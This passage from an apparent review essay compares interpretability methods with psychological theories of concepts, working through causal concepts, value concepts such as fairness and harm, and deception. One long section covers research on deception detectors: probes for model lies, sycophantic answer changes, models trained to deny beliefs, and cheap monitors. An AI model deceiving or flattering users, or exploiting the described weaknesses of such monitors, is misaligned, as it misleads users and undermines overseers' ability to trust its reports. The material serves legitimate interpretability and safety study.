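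Other critics accept that explanations matter but object to the comparison with scientific theories. They say Murphy and Medin treat several separate questions as one: what makes a concept useful, what it refers to, why its members form one category, and why concepts combine as they do. A belief that alcohol impairs judgement may explain why people call the man in the pool drunk, but it doesn't determine what "drunk" refers to. A person who wrongly blames smallpox on bad air can still think about smallpox. The experiments therefore support a more modest claim, that people at least sometimes use causal knowledge to classify things.

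### What a tool would have to find

Suppose two language models have learned about a disease in which a virus, a fever and a rash ordinarily always occur together. The first model treats the virus as the cause of both symptoms. The second treats the virus as the cause of the fever, and the fever as the cause of the rash. In ordinary cases, probes for the virus, fever and rash could be equally accurate in both models. The models' predictions differ only when something interferes with a cause. If a patient takes a drug that lowers the fever, the first model should predict that the rash will stay, and the second that it will fade.

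To find a concept of this kind, a tool would have to identify how the model relates the virus to the symptoms, including which causes which. It would also have to show that the model draws inferences from the concept, for example that a patient with the virus will probably develop a rash, and that the model's conclusions change correctly when a cause changes and the rest of the situation stays the same.

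A single direction or latent can't show by itself how a model represents the causal relations between a disease and its symptoms. It gives one number for each activation, which may indicate that the disease is present, but the number would be the same whether the model represented the fever as causing the rash or the virus as causing both. The direction may still be useful as one part of a larger mechanism. If later layers use it to predict a rash, a researcher who has found it knows where to start looking for the rest of the mechanism.

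### A test that took its criteria from Fodor

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) made an early attempt to test for more than the presence of a concept in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They started from Jerry Fodor's conditions for being a concept. Fodor held that most everyday concepts have no parts, that complex concepts such as "grey car" are built from simpler ones, and that concepts act as causes in the mind. They made 18 classes of picture with invented names, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for instance, had smooth ovals in a horizontal row.

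The researchers gave the pictures to five image networks and trained linear classifiers, or probes, on their activations, some to name the class and others to detect its parts. The networks passed most of the tests. They named about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly. A layout probe trained on only one class per layout was right about 75 per cent of the time on new classes, against 33 per cent by chance. When the researchers removed the layout direction from the activations, probes could no longer detect the layout but could usually still detect the shape and the edges.

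The last test was whether the parts affected the answer. Without layout information, the system would have had to guess between a dax and a class that differed from it only in layout. Instead, its answers about layout stayed far above chance in all five networks, so the classifier that named the pictures was evidently not relying on the direction the probe had found.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent "dax" as a unit, separately from "oval" and "horizontal". They also warn that the result may be due to their removal method, which removed only one direction per concept and looked only for linear information. (Removing more directions damaged the other concepts too.) Later work on a different concept makes the second explanation more plausible. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell true statements from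 false ones, removed its direction, and repeated the process on what was left. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each separated true from false across several kinds of statement. If layout is stored this redundantly, removing one direction would leave plenty of information for a classifier to use.

### From concepts to beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) wants interpretability to provide more than a list of the concepts a system is using. He observes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system representing "kill humans" or in one representing "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition wouldn't be enough, because the system might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards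 "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, wants and intends.

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what an activation represents. Information is what the activation correlates with in the world, and use is how it affects later processing and behaviour. Probes mainly supply evidence of information, so researchers often add an intervention to test use. Causal tracing tests use from the start. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", scrambled the activations for the tower, and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought back the answer "Paris". Apart from the activations just before the output, certain activations in the middle layers mattered most.

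Researchers can then edit such a layer so that the model answers "Rome" instead. The edited model also advised flying to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if a belief had changed. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed only some of the inferences connected to the fact, so it is doubtful that the researchers had found a belief about where the tower is.

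Researchers use other methods to look for relations between concepts. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to detect names and another to detect countries, then used a third to determine which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. If the text also mentioned Anna and France, a list of active concepts wouldn't show who lived where. The method works only for relations that researchers choose in advance, and "lives in" is a much simpler relation than "causes".

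### Swapping causes and tracing circuits

Causal abstraction is a way of testing a whole hypothesis about how a model reaches an answer. Researchers write a small causal model with named variables and propose which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable. They run the network on two inputs, copy the part for one variable from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used this method to study how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two limits. They found parts of the activations that behaved like two yes/no variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit.

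This comes closer to what the theory theory requires, because it tests what the model does when a supposed cause changes. Its weakness is the matching of variables to activations. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly general conditions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be complicated enough. They also matched networks with random weights perfectly to an algorithm for a language task that the networks couldn't do. A successful swap is therefore good evidence only if the matching is simple, which brings back assumptions such as linearity.

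Researchers who trace circuits start from the network instead of a hypothesis. To build an attribution graph, they replace parts of a model with latents that are easier to interpret, then calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In one prompt, a pregnant woman had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and the model had to pick one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The graph linked the symptoms to the answer through latents for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed those latents, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

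This is much like concluding that the man in the pool is drunk. The model seems to have found a condition that would explain the symptoms and used it to predict another symptom. But medical texts often mention pre-eclampsia and visual disturbances together, so the model could make the same prediction from that association, without any belief that one causes the other. Researchers could test this by changing the story so that something else explains the high blood pressure, then checking whether the pre-eclampsia latents become less active. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

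### Deception as a test case

Deception is a concept of this kind that researchers want to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. Under this definition, deception depends on what the speaker believes, wants and expects the other party to believe as a result, so the same false sentence could be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a play.

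Smith and colleagues borrow examples from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, having learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. One way to distinguish a learned habit like the dog's from a bluff like the poker player's is to change what the other party believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably following a habit.

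Most deception detectors don't test for causal or explanatory knowledge. Researchers typically train a linear probe on activations from honest and dishonest statements and hope it will work on new kinds of lies. They often evaluate the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random lie higher than a random honest statement. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

In their main experiments on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model abandoned its original answer to a science question because a user who claimed expertise preferred another.

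For the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as the lies. A probe that detected falsehood would have scored close to 0, and one that detected whether a statement went against the user's expectations would have scored close to 1. The probes scored 0.55, which matches neither, so they had learned something narrower than truth and quite different from deception.

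A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe can fail to transfer because training on one kind of lie didn't find the general direction. This is a good reason not to read too much into failed transfer. But steering with the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. The general direction may therefore be a useful summary for researchers that the model hardly uses.

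*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also found a mixture of general and specific signals. It describes probes for 16 types of deception in Gemma 2. For 8 of the types, the matching probe was among the three best at detecting that type. Many of the probes could detect evasion, hoaxes and forgery, perhaps because these share a signal of intent to deceive.

### When the labels are wrong

Before concluding that a probe missed a lie, researchers need to know that the model was lying. In the sycophancy data, a model that changes its answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate in mathematics may be flattering the user, or it may have changed its mind. If it changed its mind, a lie detector shouldn't flag the answer. Smith and colleagues think a prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity. After they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it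 very hard to get it to drop the claim.

Role-play creates a similar problem. In one test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture, which suggests that it was writing fiction and not trying to deceive anyone. In another test, the user asked for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter but often explained that it had done so deliberately, which it would be unlikely to do if it intended to deceive the user.

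In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get better labels. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. So they trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some, for example, believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief.

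They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. When a user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", one of these models wrote "je suis allée", the form for a female speaker. Across a range of such tasks, models trained from the newer Qwen acted on the gender belief 78 per cent of the time, and models trained from the older one did so 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the models have a concept that plays a role in inference, and a probe on the denial alone couldn't have provided it.

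The detectors did badly on these models. The table shows their median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

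Better labels therefore didn't prevent the drop in the probes' performance, which had several causes. The probe on the model's answer failed partly because its threshold was badly placed. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so it ranked many lies above honest answers. It also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the same gender lies, so this kind of lie was hard to detect even when the model had no further training. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" did well on the prompted lies, at 0.85, which suggests that training disrupted it more. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in the reasoning.

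### The same words with and without a lie

Successful transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model. All the lies came from prompts that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The probe could therefore have scored perfectly by detecting the game prompt rather than the lie.

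Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, dealt with this by comparing replies with the same wording. In part of a benchmark called Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some of the denials are true, and others are lies by a model that has given the right answer elsewhere. Llama 3.3 replied "I do not know the answer" in 78 of the lies and 112 of the honest denials. The researchers made directions by having models play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations. On these identical replies, at the model's middle layer, their main directions did no better than random ones.

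They then built a direction for knowing the answer, which is one ingredient of the lie. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model being studied could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denials after each, and subtracted the averages. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third and not at all in the fourth. It may still respond partly to the questions, since the lies and the honest denials answered different ones. But it is a good example of a single direction identifying part of a concept when it can't capture the whole.

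Al Zami and colleagues also added the scores for knowledge and deceptive character. On average, the total ranked lies above honest answers more reliably than a standard probe at the same depth in all four models, although in one of them both were close to chance. With cut-offs strict enough to flag only 1 per cent of honest answers, none of the detectors they compared caught half of the lies in any model. Adding the scores also fits the concept poorly, because a high score for knowledge can make up for a low score for deceptive character, yet a model that knows the answer and has no intention of misleading anyone isn't deceiving them.

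A better detector might have to check how the parts work together. Researchers could keep a model's knowledge fixed while changing what the listener already knows, or removing any benefit from misleading the listener, and see whether both the activations and the answer change. Even these tests would only work if there is something consistent to find. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches possible moves may often play discovered attacks without representing them anywhere, because each one is just the best move it found. If models deceive in that way, researchers could still predict the deception from a model's beliefs and goals, but they wouldn't find a direction for it.

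## Value concepts such as harm, fairness and honesty

Harm, fairness and honesty are value concepts, which evaluate as well as describe. A person who calls an act cruel, for example, both describes and condemns it. Two people can agree on every fact about how an employer divided a bonus and still disagree about whether the division was fair. Developers want models to avoid harm, treat people fairly and be honest, so researchers look for these concepts with the same tools they use to find the concepts of a bird or a shovel. Most accounts of value concepts include something that the concept of a shovel seems to lack, such as an ideal or a lasting dispute.

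### Moral templates and admired people

Schein and Gray (2017) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that moral judgement depends on a mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. On their account, people perceive harm intuitively and by degrees, and condemn an act in proportion to how harmful it seems, how bad it makes them feel and how far it breaks a norm. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article by proponents of the theory for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, explains that people compare an act that breaks a norm with a prototype of harm, and judge it more strongly the closer it matches. Kicking a puppy matches closely and burning a flag in private matches poorly, but the theory predicts that people who condemn the flag burning will also see some harm in it.

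The template is a prototype, but it is more than a list of attributes because it matters who fills each role. "The guard struck the prisoner" and "the prisoner struck the guard" mention the same people and the same act, so a probe that only added up evidence for force, intention and vulnerability could give them the same score. Critics also complain that Schein and Gray sometimes define harm as causing suffering and sometimes as causing it intentionally. An annotator labeling a car accident would need to know which definition to use.

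The philosopher Paul Churchland applied prototypes to morality as a whole. He argued that people learn moral categories from examples, much as a neural network learns to recognize faces, and that no set of rules fully captures what they have learned. On his view, moral arguments are often about which prototype a case fits best. People who disagree about abortion, for instance, may disagree about whether a fetus is close enough to their prototype of a person.

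Since Plato, philosophers have proposed definitions of justice and tested them against counterexamples. Stephen Stich, another philosopher, pointed out that this method makes sense if people's judgements rest on a definition they can't quite put into words, but that there may be no such definition to find if the judgements rest on prototypes or remembered cases.

Linda Zagzebski starts from people instead of acts. In her theory, a good person is someone like *that*, where "that" points to people we admire after reflection, and a virtue is a trait we admire in them. She models this on the idea that people could refer to water by pointing at it long before they knew its chemistry. She calls the people we admire exemplars, but her theory isn't a version of exemplar theory in psychology, because it is about what moral words refer to, not how people classify acts.

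### Ideals and true scientists

In 1985, Barsalou showed that the best examples of some categories are those closest to an ideal rather than to the average member. For example, the best food to eat on a diet would have no calories, although the foods dieters usually eat have some. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe later found that ideals also influence what people consider normal. For things such as daily television watching, the amount people called normal tended to fall between the amounts they thought average and ideal.

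If value concepts are organized around ideals, the average activation of the examples differs from the ideal, even when the examples are perfectly representative. Pushing an activation past that average might then bring it closer to the ideal instead of exaggerating the concept. But a steering vector doesn't specify how far to push, so it can also overshoot. An ideal friend, for example, is more honest than most people but still doesn't volunteer every unkind thought.

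In *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation*, Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013) proposed that some concepts have two separate standards for membership: a set of concrete attributes, and a value that those attributes usually serve. Their main example was "scientist". Participants read about George, who runs experiments and analyses data for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. They then rated two statements from 1 to 7: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that he is ultimately not truly a scientist.

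For "scientist" and similar concepts, such as "art", "teacher" and "mother", average ratings were just above the midpoint for both statements. When a pharmacist cared only about the pay, people mostly agreed that she was a pharmacist and disagreed that she wasn't truly one. They gave the opposite ratings when asked whether a striped animal with a donkey's DNA was a zebra. Knobe and colleagues concluded that George meets the concrete standard for a scientist but not the one based on the pursuit of knowledge. In *Jack is a True Scientist*, Guillermo Del Pinal and Kevin Reuter suggest that this second standard is a commitment to fulfilling an idealized function.

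In *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, Phillips and Plunkett (2023) doubt that dual-character concepts are a special kind of concept. In three studies, they found that supposedly ordinary terms can produce the same split ratings with other stories, and that supposedly dual-character terms sometimes don't. Changing the surrounding conversation also changed the ratings, even with the original stories and terms. Most of the dual-character terms don't individually produce equal agreement with both statements, which the original averages had hidden. Phillips and Plunkett think the flexible way people use words in general explains the ratings better.

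On either account, an annotator answering yes or no to "Is George a scientist?" has to choose a standard, and the label doesn't record which one. Honesty could raise the same problem, although Knobe and colleagues didn't test it. A clerk who keeps accurate records only because an auditor checks them is honest in one sense, but many people would hesitate to call him a truly honest man. Someone assessing a model that tells the truth only when it expects a test would also have to choose a standard.

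### Concepts that people argue over

In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts" such as democracy, art and social justice. People agree that these words express approval and that the things they describe have several valuable parts. They disagree about how much each part matters, and each group defends its own use of the word against the others. Gallie thought such disputes could go on indefinitely without anyone being confused.

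The same person may give different answers on different days about whether bookends are furniture, but in a contested case everyone can be sure of their answer and consistent over time. Abdelwahab and colleagues checked their labels for democracy, one of Gallie's examples of a contested concept, against a single annotator, so they could not find any disagreement between annotators.

In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) measured how much people differ over ordinary concepts. They asked 125 people to define nine concepts, including plant, jacket and chess, in 100 to 150 characters each. They then used a language model to convert each definition into a vector and compared the vectors for every pair of people. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity ranged from 0.79 for "plant" to 0.85 for "jacket". For each concept, 65 to 73 per cent of the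 variation in similarity came from some people's definitions being consistently further from everyone else's, though unusual phrasing could produce the same pattern.

The participants also chose which of two descriptions better fitted their own understanding, for example a tall oak or a potted orchid for "plant". Durstewitz and Buehler predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their definition, and were right 63.0 per cent of the time. When they used another participant's definition instead, they were right 60.6 per cent of the time. So the definitions contained some information about the individual, but most of the information that helped predict choices was common to different participants' definitions.

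None of the nine concepts tested was a value concept, although Durstewitz and Buehler mention fairness and harm as reasons for doing such work. The social concepts (game, board game and chess) were about as widely shared as plant, flower and rose, so the study gives little reason to expect concepts to vary more just because they are social. Its method could be used to test whether value concepts do. Durstewitz and Buehler also cite evidence that people tend to assume others understand a concept as they do. If so, a team of annotators might not notice that its members were using different concepts of fairness.

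### Probes for moral foundations

Several researchers who look for moral concepts in models take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory. In this theory, moral judgement draws on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Schein and Gray reject separate foundations and think that perceived harm connects all these concerns.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a linear probe for each of the six foundations, using three small models. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, which matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. A language model wrote the pairs from hand-written samples. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight. With only 16 test sentences, a single mistake changed a probe's accuracy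 by about six percentage points.

The directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts treated in the same way, so they share something but are far from identical. The shared part could represent that a text is about morality in general, or just that it is emotionally charged, which Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The theory also groups care, fairness and liberty together as concerns that protect individuals. The directions showed no sign of this grouping, but a test with only six foundations could not have reached the usual level of statistical significance.

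Further probes distinguished moral dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2 per cent accuracy. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. The direction for a conflict between care and authority lay partly in the plane of the separate directions for care and authority, and Reblitz-Richardson interprets the part outside that plane as a representation of the conflict itself. But the probes only had to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so that part could also reflect the stories' subject matter. High accuracy on this task also doesn't show whether the model represents the nurse's action as right or wrong.

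Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested a harder kind of transfer. They used a language model to expand a set of short scenarios written by psychologists to about 200 for each of five moral foundations. For each foundation, they computed a difference-of-means vector between its scenarios and others in which someone merely breaks a convention. They then used the vectors to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They tested 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them without chat training.

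All five vectors did slightly better than chance. In the models without chat training, the median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority (chance is 0.5). These figures come from the layer with the best separation, and the researchers kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label, so ordinary posts would probably be harder. Yu and colleagues describe the results as alignment with human moral perception, which seems too strong, because the vectors rank a relevant post above a comparison post only about three times in five.

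Yu and colleagues also argue that separate directions support Moral Foundations Theory over Schein and Gray's harm-based theory, but this evidence can't settle the dispute. Scenarios about disloyal friends and wounded animals differ in subject matter, so a model could separate them even if perceived harm determined how strongly people condemned both. To test Schein and Gray's theory, researchers would have to vary how harmful an act seems while keeping its moral foundation the same, then check whether the model condemns the act more strongly when it seems more harmful.

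*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) computes difference-of-means vectors for the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition and benevolence. Schwartz arranged these values in a circle to show how they relate to one another. Separate vectors can represent that structure only through the angles between them, so a researcher who tested the vectors one at a time would miss it.

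### Harmful requests and refusals

Safety researchers often apply "harmful" to requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the models they studied represented whether a request was harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Changing the harmfulness representation could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while changing the refusal representation affected its willingness to answer but not its assessment of the request. Using a model's refusals to label requests as harmful therefore confuses harmfulness with refusal.

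*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal with moral judgement. OLMo-3, the model studied most closely, relied on signs of harm when refusing requests and made little use of the wider moral information it used to judge right and wrong. Results differed between model families, and a Llama model's refusals seemed to draw on a wider range of moral content. A vector computed from refused and accepted requests is therefore not a good guide to a model's concept of harm, let alone of wrongdoing.

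### Persona vectors and their opposites

A persona vector is a difference-of-means vector for a character trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) made vectors for evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong), impoliteness and humour. For each trait, they described a character with the trait and one with its opposite, and had the model write responses for each character. A second language model scored every response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the intended character. They discarded responses with low scores and averaged the activations for the rest. The written description works like a definition, and the cut-off reduces the graded scores to a yes or no.

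These vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3 7B's training, and vectors from early in training could still steer the finished chat model. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. As with impatience, quite different directions could bring out the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that different ways of eliciting a trait produced vectors that captured different facets of it.

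When a judge scores how strongly a text shows a trait, the scoring favours obvious displays. In one example of an evil response, the model gives obviously bad advice, telling someone who has found a neighbour's wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A person who wanted to do harm might give advice that sounded helpful, which a judge would probably score as less evil.

The choice of opposite also shapes the concept. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) defines 53 traits, each with a written description of its high and low ends. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), the opposite of "sycophantic" is "honest", but a model that lied bluntly would be neither, and one that was truthful and encouraging could seem to be both. *Neural Transparency* also tested how well vector scores predicted the traits a chatbot would show. The scores accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation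 for empathy, toxicity and several other traits, but only about 56 per cent for sycophancy. The poor choice of opposite may have contributed, although the paper mentions other possible causes, such as refusals that reduced the training data for some traits.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, represented honesty with seven honest characters, including a whistleblower, a fact checker, an ombudsman and an archivist, and eight deceptive ones, including a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a broker. This resembles Zagzebski's approach because the researchers point to figures instead of relying on a single definition. The result depends on which characters they choose. Their honest characters mostly have jobs that involve disclosing or recording information, and the questions the characters answered were about leaving things out. A doctor who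 keeps a patient's secret is also honest, but might look more like the gatekeeper.

Mahadik and Skapars used five sycophancy datasets, which fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. The word "sycophancy" may cover two kinds of behaviour that a model represents differently, or the clusters may differ in something else, such as question format.

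### Fairness in each tool

Suppose an employer has a £900 bonus to divide between Ann, who did two thirds of the work on a project, and Ben, who did one third. Some people think an equal split is fair, and others think each person's share should match their contribution. Yu and colleagues note that recent versions of Moral Foundations Theory divide fairness into equality and proportionality for much this reason. Now suppose there are ten annotators, and four care about equality and six about contribution.

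| Division | Four annotators | Six annotators | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| £450 each | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| £600 to Ann, £300 to Ben | Unfair | Fair | Fair |

Ten annotators who all cared about contribution would have produced the same majority labels. A linear probe trained on these labels could achieve perfect accuracy without representing equality. Training on the share of people who say yes would help with graded concepts, but here it would produce scores of 0.4 and 0.6, which make both divisions look borderline when no annotator thought either was. To preserve the disagreement, researchers would have to keep each annotator's labels and perhaps train a separate probe for each standard.

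Researchers have removed disagreement from their data. Yu and colleagues kept only the posts with confident labels, as did Abdelwahab and colleagues when they checked their labels for envy. The effect on a fairness probe is a prediction, though it follows directly from the arithmetic. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to language models, reports that alignment training makes the values that models express more uniform. If so, a probe might also show little disagreement because the model itself represents little.

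The choice of examples and non-examples determines which kind of unfairness a difference-of-means vector measures. In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers, one for whether somebody broke a rule and one for whether people were treated unequally without good reason. A student who copies in an exam is at (1, 0), and a company whose official pay scale gives women less for the same work is at (0, 1). If the examples all involve cheating and the non-examples are neutral events at (0, 0), the vector is (1, 0). The company's pay scale then scores zero for unfairness, the same as a neutral event.

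There is already evidence that the choice of examples changes what a vector for sycophancy or evil captures. For fairness, this is mostly a prediction, but two results from Yu and colleagues fit it. In three of their four Llama models, the fairness vector gave posts about fairness lower scores than the comparison posts in at least part of the network. And in 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Yu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards compliance, but the pattern also appears in six of the seven models without chat training. Their category also pairs fairness with cheating. Cheating in an exam and defying a teacher both break rules, so the scenarios themselves may have brought fairness and authority closer together.

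A sparse autoencoder may split fairness into separate latents for different topics. Yu and colleagues looked for the latents closest to each moral foundation's vector and had a language model describe them. For care, they found separate latents for physical suffering and emotional distress. In a Qwen model, one of the fairness latents was about corporate responsibility and business ethics. A researcher who relied on that latent to detect unfairness might miss cases outside business, such as a parent treating a child unfairly.

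Care has therefore been shown to be scattered across latents, and fairness probably is too. This scattering may not reflect how the model divides the concept, since larger dictionaries tend to split general concepts anyway. The descriptions are also based on the passages where each latent was most active, so they may misrepresent what it does elsewhere. Even a complete list of topics, such as workplaces, courts and families, wouldn't contain the standard that makes an act in any of them unfair.

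Steering a model towards fairness may make it display the value more without improving its judgement. Yu and colleagues steered the models with their vectors and measured the change in the models' scores on a moral questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, scores rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength of the vector. This is partly because the researchers chose the layer where scores responded most steeply. General knowledge scores changed little at the strengths they used.

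These results show that steering can control how strongly a model endorses fairness. Steered models might still judge fairness poorly, just as a person who always endorses fairness can divide bonuses unfairly, but the questionnaire doesn't test this. Researchers could test it with pairs of cases that differ only in whether someone was treated unfairly. If the vector improves judgement, the model should get better at telling the two cases apart. If it only makes the model talk about fairness more, the model might condemn both cases more strongly without distinguishing them any better. The test would have to use cases where equal division and division by contribution lead to the same verdict, or else specify which standard applies.

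### When a coarse direction is enough

A monitor can detect harm without a theory of justice. Mahadik and Skapars note that developers often use a probe that takes little compute to decide which conversations to send to a classifier that takes more. The probe only has to rank most of the harmful conversations above most of the harmless ones, because the classifier can handle the difficult cases. If Schein and Gray are right that people judge harm by how closely an act matches a template, even a rough measure of that match should catch the worst acts.

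Good evidence supports this view. Mahadik and Skapars combined their deceptive and sycophantic characters with the harmless opposites and found the main directions in which the characters' activations varied. Probes that used only these few directions transferred better between many pairs of datasets than probes that used the whole activation. The largest gains came where ordinary probes transferred worst, including between the two clusters of sycophancy data. A probe with fewer directions available has less opportunity to learn patterns specific to one dataset. The models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and accuracy sometimes fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues also found that a detector based on a model's own representation of harmfulness performed at least as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe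 content.

Steering can also work without a precise concept. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for critical roles, such as a judge or a sceptic, reduced sycophancy. Their effect was 68 per cent as large as that of a purpose-made vector in a Gemma model and 98 per cent as large in a Qwen model. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-made one, so their success doesn't identify the model's concept of sycophancy.

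The argument for coarse directions is strongest when people agree on the clear cases and a second check follows. A detector for dangerous requests can meet both conditions, but a detector for unfair pay decisions often can't, because people disagree even about ordinary cases such as Ann and Ben's bonus. Sending such a case to a classifier that uses more compute wouldn't help if the developers had trained it on the same majority labels.

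## Whether measurements inside a model can tell the theories apart

A theory of concepts describes both what is stored and the process that uses it, while a vector describes at most what is stored. This is the strongest objection to matching interpretability tools to theories by their mathematics, such as pairing a difference of means with prototype theory and a nearest-neighbour probe with exemplar theory.

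Suppose a model stores the activations of 100 birds, e₁ to e₁₀₀, and measures similarity by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. The average similarity between a new activation h and the stored birds is:

(e₁·h + e₂·h + … + e₁₀₀·h) / 100 = p·h

Here p is the average of the 100 birds, so a model that keeps every bird gives the same answer to every input as a model that keeps only their average. Their answers differ only if the process is more complex, for example if similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in the generalized context model.

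A linear probe specifies a process for classifying activations, but the researcher chose that process, and the model may use the same activations differently.

### Summaries made at the moment of use

Hintzman's (1986) *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* is a well-known demonstration of the problem. Its simulated memory, MINERVA 2, stores each experience as a separate trace and never stores a summary. Yet when cued with a category name, it retrieves a blend of traces that is a prototype.

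The same choice arises for word meanings, as Jones (2018) explains in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*. Word2Vec summarizes each word's uses during training and keeps one vector per word, so the vector for "bank" blends the river and money senses. A model by Kwantes stores a record of which documents each word appeared in and computes a summary only when someone looks the word up. Both models produce similar representations for synonyms, even synonyms that never occur together.

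Barsalou argued in 1990 that storing examples and storing abstractions can produce the same behaviour. An abstraction can keep as much detail as the behaviour requires, and a system that stores examples can summarize them whenever a summary is useful. For example, if creatures have six yes/no attributes, a table of how often each of the 64 combinations has occurred could count as either a summary of a category or a list of its members.

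This difficulty remains when researchers measure activations, because a model computes them only while it processes a text. A prototype-like activation for "bird" might reflect a summary that the model formed in training, or one just assembled from more detailed information in its weights.

### Prototypes, examples and boundaries in one formula

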